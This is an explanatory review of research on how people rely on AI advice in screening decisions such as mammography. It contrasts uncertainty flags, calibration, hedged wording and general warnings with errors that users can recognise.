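# AI advice that admits doubt and AI advice that is visibly wrong: how users respond in screening decisions

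## The difference between admitting doubt and being seen to err

An AI adviser recommends a judgement on a case and leaves the decision to a person. AI advisers now assist with much screening work, which means examining many cases, few of which contain the target, to decide which need further action. Radiologists use them on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), pharmacists on prescriptions, security officers on luggage scans and recruiters on job applications. All of these systems sometimes make mistakes. Users can learn of a system's limits from a warning attached to its advice, or by finding out for themselves that the advice is wrong.

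A radiologist reading a mammogram with AI help might see a suspicion score flagged "low certainty" and be unable to tell whether the score is right. If the system instead outlined a small cluster of calcium and scored it 95 out of 100 with no flag, she might check the images from two and four years ago, find the same cluster unchanged, and conclude that it is harmless.

The flag is signalled doubt, which means that the system indicates, along with its advice, that it may be wrong about this case. The flag appears before anyone knows the truth, and it is a prediction that can itself be wrong, because a system may flag a mammogram that it has judged correctly. The mark on the calcium is a visible error, meaning wrong advice that the user recognises as wrong. Because the system's output is what is in question, the user needs evidence from elsewhere to recognise the error, such as knowledge of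 anatomy, an older image or a biopsy result some weeks later.

*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the same sort of AI mark can be an obvious mistake to a radiologist who has earlier mammograms but leave one without them unsure. The researchers took 120 Norwegian screening mammograms that two AI models had both placed in the top 5% for risk, although no cancer appeared within six years. Around 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone. Two experienced breast radiologists called 56 of 60 examinations negative when they had earlier mammograms to compare, but only 35 of 60 when they had none. They scored most of the rest "probably benign", which is enough to send a case to a consensus meeting in the Norwegian programme. The two sets of 60 contained different examinations. The reviewers also knew that none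 of the women had cancer, so radiologists in routine screening would probably dismiss fewer of the marks.

### Four cases, and a further split

Advice can be right or wrong, and the system can show doubt or not, which gives four cases. The examples here are for a system that recommends no further tests.

| | Doubt shown | No doubt shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | The woman is healthy. The flag costs the reader time and may lead her to discard good advice. | The woman is healthy. A reader who follows the advice decides correctly. |
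| **Advice wrong** | The woman has cancer. The flag gives the reader a reason to look again. | The woman has cancer. This is a confident error: wrong advice with high stated confidence or no sign of doubt. |

The "doubt shown" column includes all advice that signals doubt, whether the advice is right or wrong. Only some of the wrong advice in the bottom row is visibly wrong. An error is hidden if the user has no means of recognising it when deciding, for instance when the tumour leaves no trace on the image. Between visible and hidden errors are those that the user could have recognised but overlooked.

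AI errors that users overlook are not rare. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening programme read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the system failed to mark when they read alone, and 39% when they used the system. They could have recognised many of these errors. The sample is small and the aided reading always came second, but a drop of that size is hard to explain by the order alone.

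An AI system can admit doubt and be visibly wrong on the same image. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a system that gives each mammogram a probability-of-malignancy score and a separate estimate of how uncertain that score is. Dutch researchers ran it on past screening examinations. One 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer received a score of 40, too low for the system to recall her for further tests, with an uncertainty of 0.86, high enough to count as unsure. Both radiologists had flagged the breast at the time, so they could have recognised the system's mistake. A 52-year-old with an early cancer received a score of 30, and the system classed this wrong verdict as certain. One of her two radiologists had scored the breast as normal and the other as suspicious, so the error might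 have been visible to only one of them. The radiologists had read these images without the AI output, so we can infer from the two cases what they could recognise, but not how they would have reacted to the uncertainty flag.

A low suspicion score is different from doubt. In the Dutch system, a score of 2 out of 100 can mean high confidence that the breast is healthy.

At least one experiment has varied both whether AI advice was correct and how certain the system appeared. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports participants' confidence in their own decisions on a scale from 1 to 7. Among participants who saw no explanation, mean confidence was 5.86 with correct advice and 5.70 with incorrect advice, compared with 5.88 when displayed certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. Across all groups, participants' confidence varied more with displayed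 certainty (partial eta squared of 0.12) than with whether the advice was correct (0.03). The differences are small on a seven-point scale, and being confident in a decision is not the same as following the advice.

### Doubt about one case and a poor record

An AI system's flag of doubt applies to a single case, such as the mammogram on the screen, while its record covers many cases. A system with an excellent record can therefore flag doubt about a mammogram, and one that is wrong on a third of cases may never flag anything. Users add each error they see to their tally of the system's record, but a flag doesn't change that tally until somebody learns the outcome.

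Users seem to weigh admitted doubt and visible error differently. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Rechkemmer and Yin found that a system's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers were correct, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of chatbots that decline to answer, recommends measuring users' views of the single response separately from their views of the whole system. A radiologist may well find one score useless and still think the system is good.

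### Two uses of "epistemic uncertainty"

Many writers call an adviser's doubt "epistemic uncertainty", a term with a strict and a loose use. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, explain the strict use with a human adviser. You want to buy a luxury house in the city and ask your aunt, an estate agent who knows rural homes, what it should cost. She gives a wide price range. If the range is wide because she has never sold such a house, her uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. Her uncertainty is aleatoric if the range is wide because similar houses sell at very different prices. More examples of the same data cannot remove this variation, though a new kind of information, such as a survey of the building, might still help.

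In loose use, "epistemic uncertainty" covers any admission of not knowing, whatever the cause. "Signalled doubt" is the better term for that, since it leaves the cause open. A "low certainty" flag on a mammogram may reflect a kind of breast that was scarce in the training data, or a shadow that turns out to be cancer in half of all such images, and the radiologist cannot tell which from the flag alone. Holstein and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly showed users a single combined figure or only one of the two kinds of uncertainty.

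Even the strict use is not fully settled. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the same two words for several distinct mathematical quantities. *Position* (2025) explains that some researchers equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among candidate models, while others look at how many models remain possible or how well the training data support a prediction. The line between chance and lack of knowledge also depends on the analysis. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would then count as a lack of knowledge.

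*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further, with a proof. It constructs a case in which the outcome depends entirely on one hidden fact with two equally likely values, so the uncertainty is log 2, or one bit. More data of the kind the system meets in use never reduces this uncertainty, because such data never reveals the fact. A single observation of another kind reduces it to zero, so the uncertainty is not due to chance. Similarly, in screening, a million more mammograms may leave a shadow ambiguous when one biopsy would settle the question. When someone promises that more data will remove a system's doubt, it is therefore worth asking what kind of data they mean.

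### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the user's attitude to the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A radiologist who strongly agrees that she can depend on the system has high trust. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether, or how far, her decision follows the advice. She relies on the system when she recalls a woman because it marked the image. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that trust and reliance can differ, since a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. They reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of reliance, and 20 of these tested novices, so most of this evidence comes from lay people.

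Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when a system approves a tenfold overdose and the pharmacist approves it too. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a system correctly marks a knife in a bag and the security officer waves the bag through. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was a mock-up, so these figures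 show how radiologists responded to supposed AI advice, not the error rate of any product.

Perfect reliance means following all right advice and no wrong advice. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) doubt that this is a sensible goal, because a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would hardly need the adviser. A more realistic goal includes a sense of when to be suspicious, which AI advice could in principle give users by admitting doubt.

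An AI's stated doubt reflects how often it errs only if the AI is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a calibrated system reports 80% confidence in its judgments of luggage scans, 80 in 100 of those judgments are correct. If only 60 are correct, the system is overconfident. Sarah Verboom of the Dutch team says in the RSNA release that this is a common fault of the neural networks behind mammography systems. Correcting overconfidence may change how users respond. In a cancer-screening task described in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants were more likely to switch to the AI's suggestion when they saw a calibrated probability than when they saw the raw one.

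### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

A screener can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to flag a case that contains the target, such as not recalling a woman who has cancer. A false alarm is flagging a case without the target, such as recalling a healthy woman for a biopsy. In hiring, if the target is a suitable applicant, a miss is rejecting a good candidate and a false alarm is interviewing an unsuitable one.

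Prevalence, the share of screened cases that contain the target, is very low in cancer screening. Martiniussen and colleagues report that in the Norwegian programme in 2017–2021, about 33 of every 1,000 examinations led to a recall and 6.2 to a cancer diagnosis, leaving roughly 27 false alarms. Another 1.8 cancers per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. Some of these were misses, though others will have grown after the examination. Counting both groups, the prevalence was about 8 in 1,000.

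When prevalence is low, good calibration guarantees less than it seems to. A system that called every one of those mammograms normal with 99.2% confidence would be well calibrated but would miss every cancer.

### What a fair comparison requires

To find out whether a flag of doubt or a visible error makes radiologists more careful, a researcher needs to compare AI systems that are equally accurate. Otherwise, the system that visibly errs may simply be less accurate, and users may have good reason to follow it less.

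*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difficulty in a related question. Four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms from 220 women, after a first reading by either an AI system or a human colleague. The odds of a correct final decision were lower when the AI read first (odds ratio 0.75, where 1 means no difference). But the AI was also the less accurate first reader, with a specificity (the share of healthy cases it cleared) of 71.5%, against 84.5% for the human colleagues. After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, the odds ratio was 2.14 in favour of the AI-first arrangement. The raw comparison had hidden the fact that the second readers were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than their colleagues'.

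Even when overall accuracy is equal, the comparison can be unfair if the cases differ, because systems do not flag doubt at random. The Dutch system separated cancers from healthy breasts less well on the examinations it classed as uncertain, and these came more often from younger women with dense breasts. Radiologists who slow down at a flag may therefore be responding to a difficult image that would have slowed them anyway. An experiment can separate the effect of the flag from the difficulty of the image by showing the same image with the same advice, once with the flag and once without, either to different readers or to the same readers after a long enough interval. It needs to include both correct and incorrect advice to distinguish better judgement from a general reluctance to follow the system.

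Finally, the researcher has to check that users noticed the error. Neither trust scores nor reliance can establish this, as Peters and colleagues argue, because a person who follows wrong advice may have missed the mistake or may have seen it and followed the advice anyway. Rejecting wrong advice doesn't prove that a user noticed an error either. On mammograms where the AI had marked something harmless, the specificity of the ten British readers rose from 21% alone to 39% with the system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images, a normal mammogram with three AI marks. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they read alone, and two did so with the AI. The AI's marks had scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The readers may have recognised the marks as false, or they may have taken the low scores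 as reassurance, in which case there was no visible error.

To learn whether users noticed an error, researchers can ask for a judgement before the advice appears, or ask after each case whether the advice was correct. But asking may itself make people more watchful, and a vague suspicion is hard to report. The radiologists who notice an error are also likely to be the more skilled ones. If researchers compare only them with everyone who saw a doubt flag, they will mistake care that those radiologists would have taken anyway for an effect of the visible error.

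## How a system signals doubt

Before a radiologist sees a "low certainty" flag, software has to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, engineers have to check that estimate against real outcomes, and a designer has to turn the result into something a busy reader can take in. A mistake at any of these stages can make the flag misleading. Even when the calculation is sound, the flag's effect on users depends partly on how it is displayed.

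### From repeated predictions to a measure of doubt

A neural network that classifies mammograms outputs a probability of cancer, such as 0.5. This number alone does not show how much of the doubt is aleatoric (due to chance) and how much is epistemic (due to a lack of knowledge). Engineers therefore often collect several predictions for the same image and measure how closely they agree.

Holstein and colleagues name dropout and ensembles among the ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. Dropout means switching off a random selection of the network's units. Engineers normally do this only during training, but they can also do it when the network reads a new image. If they run the image through 20 times, each run uses a slightly different part of the network and produces a slightly different probability. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately, for example from different random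 starting points. With either method, the predictions tend to agree on images that resemble the training data and to differ on images that do not.

The standard deviation of the predictions is a simple measure of the scatter. To split the doubt into aleatoric and epistemic parts, engineers often use entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, it is

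H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 0.5. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of the separate predictions, and the epistemic part is whatever remains:

epistemic = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose an ensemble of four networks reads two mammograms. On image A, every network gives a 0.5 probability of cancer. On image B, two networks give a high probability and two give a low one.

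| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Four predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.53 bits |

The average is the same for both images, but on image B more than half of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

For a quantity such as a price, engineers can do the same with variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose one model estimates a house's price at $300,000 and another at $340,000, and both estimate a standard deviation of $30,000 for the prices of such houses. In thousands of dollars, the variation in prices contributes 30² = 900 to the variance, and the disagreement between the models contributes 20² = 400, because each estimate is 20 away from their average. The total is 1,300, so the combined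 standard deviation is about $36,000.

The epistemic figure measures only the disagreement among the networks that the engineers trained. Four networks that all learned from one hospital's images may agree on a wrong answer about an image from a different scanner, and the figure will then be close to zero. The aleatoric figure may also be wrong in such a case because, as Holstein and colleagues point out, a model may misjudge how much outcomes vary when a case differs greatly from the training data.

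### Checking stated confidence against outcomes

Engineers check calibration on cases with known outcomes that the system did not train on. They sort its judgements into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct judgements. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Here is an invented example with 1,000 judgements of luggage scans.

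| Judgements in bin | Average stated confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 120 (60%) | 5 points | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| 300 | 75% | 195 (65%) | 10 points | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 500 | 95% | 435 (87%) | 8 points | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |

The expected calibration error is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 percentage points, or 0.08. The system is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Comparing only the overall averages, 81% stated confidence and 75% correct, would give a gap of 6 points, because the underconfidence partly cancels out the overconfidence.

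Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a system reports 80% confidence for 100 mammograms of dense breasts and 100 of fatty breasts. If it is right on 70 of the first group and 90 of the second, it is right on 160 of 200, or 80%. The gap is zero, even though the reported confidence is too high for dense breasts and too low for fatty ones. Because a low overall calibration error can hide errors like these, in screening it makes sense to repeat the check for separate groups of patients and for the few cases that contain the target.

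If the check shows that the system is overconfident, engineers can adjust its output afterwards. In the luggage example, they might turn a raw "95%" into "87%". A simple adjustment like this changes the numbers but keeps the cases in the same order, so the scores get no better at separating right judgements from wrong ones. A security officer cannot tell from one bag whether "95%" is justified, though she may learn to discount it over many bags.

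### What appears on the screen

For image B, a designer could show a number ("probability of cancer: 50%") or a frequency ("of 100 images like this, about 50 show cancer"). Researchers have also tried frequencies in skin-cancer screening. Either display would look the same for image A, but a range of 10% to 90% would show that the networks disagree about image B, and a histogram would show two groups of predictions with nothing between them. The designer could also use a phrase such as "low certainty", but someone would have to decide how uncertain a prediction must be to get that label. Some interfaces attach doubt to single words or reasoning steps rather than to the whole answer.

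Giving users more detail about a system's uncertainty does not always help them. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which people, including experts, often misread numbers and graphs of uncertainty. People tend to find phrases more intuitive, but phrases are less precise, and two readers may interpret "high uncertainty" quite differently.

### Doubt in a language model's words

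Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text piece by piece, and each piece has a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, not the probability that the sentence is true. If a pharmacist asks whether a dose is safe, a model might give a probability of 30% each to "Yes, it is safe", "That dose is fine" and "The dose is within the limits", and 10% in total to various warnings. The answer that the dose is safe then has a probability of 90%, although each sentence expressing it has only 30%. Even the 90% could be far too high if the training text often repeated a false claim about the drug.

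A model also generates phrases like "I'm not sure, but" because they are a likely continuation, given its training text and any later training in how to reply. Unless developers train for it, nothing ties the phrase to the probability of the answer that follows. Kim and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which language models regularly expressed confidence and doubt in words that matched their accuracy poorly. In 2023, another team prompted GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to express its certainty and found its expressions of high certainty especially unreliable. These findings show that worded doubt can be a poor guide to accuracy, but the models are old, so they don't show how large the mismatch is in current systems.

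Developers can signal doubt without relying on the model's own wording. They might ask the model the same question 20 times, count how many answers agree in meaning, and have a separate program add "not sure" when fewer than 15 do. This resembles an ensemble and can miss errors for the same reason, since the model can give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

### Chance or missing knowledge

Splitting uncertainty into two parts takes effort, and it only pays off on the screen if users do something different with each part. Holstein and colleagues tested this in two experiments on house prices, each with 80 American lay participants. Participants estimated a price, saw a range that they believed came from an AI, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

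weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of advice of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Someone who first guesses $300,000, gets advice of $400,000 and settles on $375,000 has a weight of 0.75. Because the AI gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint as its estimate.

In the first experiment, each participant valued 12 houses, with ranges from 3% to 90% either side of the AI's estimate. Half were told that the width of the range came from "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and half from "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). All had to pass a test on the meaning of their term. Reliance fell as the ranges widened (coefficient −0.338, p < 0.001), while the label made no difference overall (−0.003, p = 0.95). The estimated fall was about 50% steeper under the "knowledge" label, but not statistically significantly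 so (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues nevertheless describe a more pronounced decrease for epistemic uncertainty in their conclusion, which is more than this result supports.

The second experiment used 16 homes. One group saw only the total range, and the other also saw a level for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The levels ranked each home against the others, so "very high" knowledge uncertainty could still be a small part of the total. Average reliance was similar with the levels (0.45) and without them (0.48, p = 0.315).

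When participants saw the uncertainty levels and their first estimate lay outside the range, moving from "very low" to "very high" reduced the weight of advice by 0.27 for data uncertainty and by 0.24 for knowledge uncertainty. The two declines did not differ significantly. The mean weight was 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. The median with both very high was 0, so at least half of these responses ignored the advice. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants rejected advice more often when they could see that one kind of uncertainty was high (adjusted p = 0.026 for data and 0.053 for knowledge).

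Users can also read a wide range as agreement with their own estimate. Participants moved much less towards the midpoint when their first estimate already lay inside the AI's range (coefficients of −0.574 and −0.384 in the two experiments), and a wider range is more likely to contain that estimate. A low weight of advice in such cases does not necessarily mean distrust. Someone who guesses $300,000 and sees a range of $200,000 to $600,000 sees nothing that contradicts her guess, and may feel that the range confirms it more than a precise estimate would.

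*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. In the experiment, 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with AI help. Showing either kind reduced reliance compared with showing none, but uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced it more than uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge, the opposite of the trend in the first house-price experiment. Showing uncertainty also modestly raised satisfaction and perceived usefulness.

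The evidence gives designers no dependable rule about which label makes users more cautious. The choice of label might matter more for what users do next. Holstein and colleagues suggest that a warning about a gap in the model's knowledge could prompt a doctor with a rare case to consult another expert. Their experiments could not test this, because participants could only keep or change an estimate. The researchers also did not examine whether relying less on the AI improved participants' estimates.

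### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Hedges that mean nearly the same thing can affect users differently. In 2023, Kim and colleagues asked 404 American online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions of the kind the public might look up. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them right and half wrong. One of these groups saw the answers unaltered. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the answers. One group saw a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

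| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

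First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. An exploratory breakdown by whether the AI was right indicates that accuracy rose because participants over-relied on the AI less. Over-reliance was still substantial. When the AI was wrong, participants did much better without it than with an AI that used either type of hedge.

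The group that saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") and the group that saw impersonal hedges did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that "I'm not sure" is the stronger warning. Within each group, hedging reduced agreement more when it was impersonal. Participants who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. With first-person hedges, the drop from 79.5% to 73.4% was not significant. One possible reading is that an impersonal hedge mainly affects the answer it is attached to, while "I'm not sure" makes people warier of the whole system.

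The participants' comments fit this reading. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also significantly less willing to depend on the system than those in the other two AI groups, although beliefs about its competence and honesty barely changed.

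When the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered users' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If an AI hedged at random, the gains would outweigh the losses if it were wrong half the time, but the losses would be far larger than the gains if it were wrong on only one question in 20.

### General warnings

Many products carry a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", instead of signalling doubt about particular cases. The difference matters most to users who cannot check the advice. Suppose a system that checks prescriptions carries an accurate warning that it is wrong 20% of the time. A pharmacist with no other information does best to follow every recommendation, as she would have without the warning. If the system instead flagged the doubtful prescriptions, she would know which ones to look up. A general warning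 can improve her decisions only by prompting her to use evidence she already has or can easily get.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in a task where checking was easy. Lay participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells, based on which colour was in the majority. For 60 pictures, they saw a mock AI's recommendation. It was wrong on ten pictures, all with a 60-to-40 split in the same direction. They then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second (198 participants) and third (243) compared a general warning that AI can be biased and wrong with no warning. The third also had a group that worked without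 AI throughout.

The table gives participants' error rates on the type of picture the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
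| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the information had a small but significant effect overall (partial eta squared of 0.043). Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, but the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant. The clearest contrast was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, by which time uninformed participants were following the wrong advice more often. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced errors, again with a small effect (0.039).

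The third experiment repeated the second but did not find the same protection. While the AI was on, warned participants made almost as many errors as unwarned ones, and about eight times as many as people working alone. With the AI off, only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than those who had never had AI advice. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from adopting the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so most of the evidence for a lasting benefit comes from the second experiment.

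Most participants knew that the AI could be wrong. In the third experiment, 85% of warned and 81% of unwarned participants reported noticing errors in its advice, and both groups estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still made errors on about a third of the pictures where the AI was wrong. Unlike the warning, a flag on the 60-to-40 pictures would have shown them which pictures needed closer attention.

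A longer warning does not necessarily solve this problem. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that short disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of language models. Each card described a risk, showed a poor answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some participants saw risks specific to health, and some also read why language models produce such errors. All 500 participants, American adults, then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

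The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45, a moderate effect). Describing health-specific risks lowered it more than describing general ones (d = −0.26), while the explanations of how errors arise had no clear additional effect (p = 0.071). But participants who saw the cards were no more confident than the disclaimer group about when to use a language model (3.85 compared with 3.97, p = 0.227). In an exploratory analysis, confidence rose only among those who already knew more about AI.

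Because the cards contained worked examples of bad answers, the drop in trust may have come partly from seeing errors rather than from reading about risks. One participant had thought some of the answers were fine until reading on the card what was wrong with them. The study measured attitudes, not reliance, so it doesn't show whether participants would have rejected wrong advice more often or right advice less often. Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

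## When users can see that the advice is wrong

A user can find an error in AI advice in several ways. She might recognise it from her own knowledge, or by comparing the advice with a record. The system's explanation might contradict itself, or cite a source that she can check. Otherwise, she may learn of the error later, from the outcome. These methods all depend on the user, and each fails in circumstances that are common in screening work.

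### What the user already knows

Suppose an AI system marks a small bulge on a brain artery as a possible aneurysm, a weak spot in the vessel wall that can burst. An experienced radiologist knows that some healthy arteries widen like a funnel where a small branch leaves them, so she looks for a branch at the tip of the bulge, finds one, and dismisses the mark. A novice looking at the same image sees the bulge but doesn't know that the branch matters, so he accepts the finding.

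In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, whose false marks included a funnel of this kind. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The three groups therefore performed about equally without AI and differed only when they saw its wrong suggestions. Each group was very small, but *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

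Experience does not always protect users from wrong advice, because they need to know the right answer firmly enough to keep it when the system disagrees. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers did far worse with wrong suggestions. Moderately experienced readers were hardly better protected than novices, and according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Readers had to place each image in a category on a standard scale of suspicion. Neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, and there may be no single feature, like the branch at the tip of the bulge, that shows which one is right.

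### A reference to compare with

A reference can make up for what the user doesn't know or can't judge from the case alone. The two Norwegian radiologists dismissed far more of the AI's false marks when they had earlier mammograms. The user has to know which reference applies and how to read it, and the reference has to be independent of the system. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg, but a nurse has typed 21 kg into the record. For a drug dosed at 10 mg per kilogram, the system recommends 210 mg instead of 120 mg. A careful pharmacist who repeats the calculation from the same record will also get 210 mg, and will approve the overdose with more confidence than if she had not checked.

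### When the user and the system make the same mistake

A user won't see a conflict with the system's advice if her own judgement is wrong in the same way. How often this happens depends on whether the two tend to fail on the same cases. Imagine a security officer who classifies 70 of 100 luggage scans correctly alone, and a system that classifies 80 correctly. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right about roughly 14 of the 20 scans the system gets wrong, and wrong about the other 6. If they tend to fail on the same scans, she may be wrong about all 20, and then none of the system's errors will conflict with her own judgement.

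However, disagreement is only weak evidence that the system is wrong. If the officer's errors are unrelated to the system's, she will disagree with it on 38 scans, and the system will be right on 24 of them and wrong on 14. To recognize an error by the system, she needs some further reason to think that she is right.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which many users shared the system's mistakes. In it, 308 American adults answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance, making half of them wrong, and chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly. When Theta gave an answer with no explanation or source, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2%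 of the right ones. They were also more confident when Theta was wrong (4.92 compared with 4.55 on a seven-point scale). The wrong answers looked more plausible to them. The researchers reasonably attribute this to their choice of questions, but the same will happen on any topic with a common misconception.

Agreement can also make users more confident in a judgement they have not re-examined. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their classification, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The study describes this as possible "passive reassurance". If the AI and the trainee have both missed a cancer, this reassurance makes the trainee less likely to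 look again.

### Contradictions and sources

A contradiction inside an explanation is the only cue that users can spot with almost no knowledge of the subject. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. A reader who knows nothing about Brazil can find this error if she reads the figures and does a short calculation.

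In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself (p = 0.002). With no explanation, they agreed with about 73%. Explanations therefore made wrong answers more persuasive unless they contained a contradiction, and even then participants accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers did not plant the contradictions but found them in three of the twelve wrong explanations that ChatGPT had written for the study, so those three questions may have differed from the others in further ways.

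The other nine wrong explanations had no contradictions, so even the most attentive reader would have found nothing wrong. An explanation can follow logically from a false premise. In a smaller study of 16 ChatGPT users before the experiment, one participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT started from the wrong board size. The participant accepted the answer at first and found the mistake only after checking sources.

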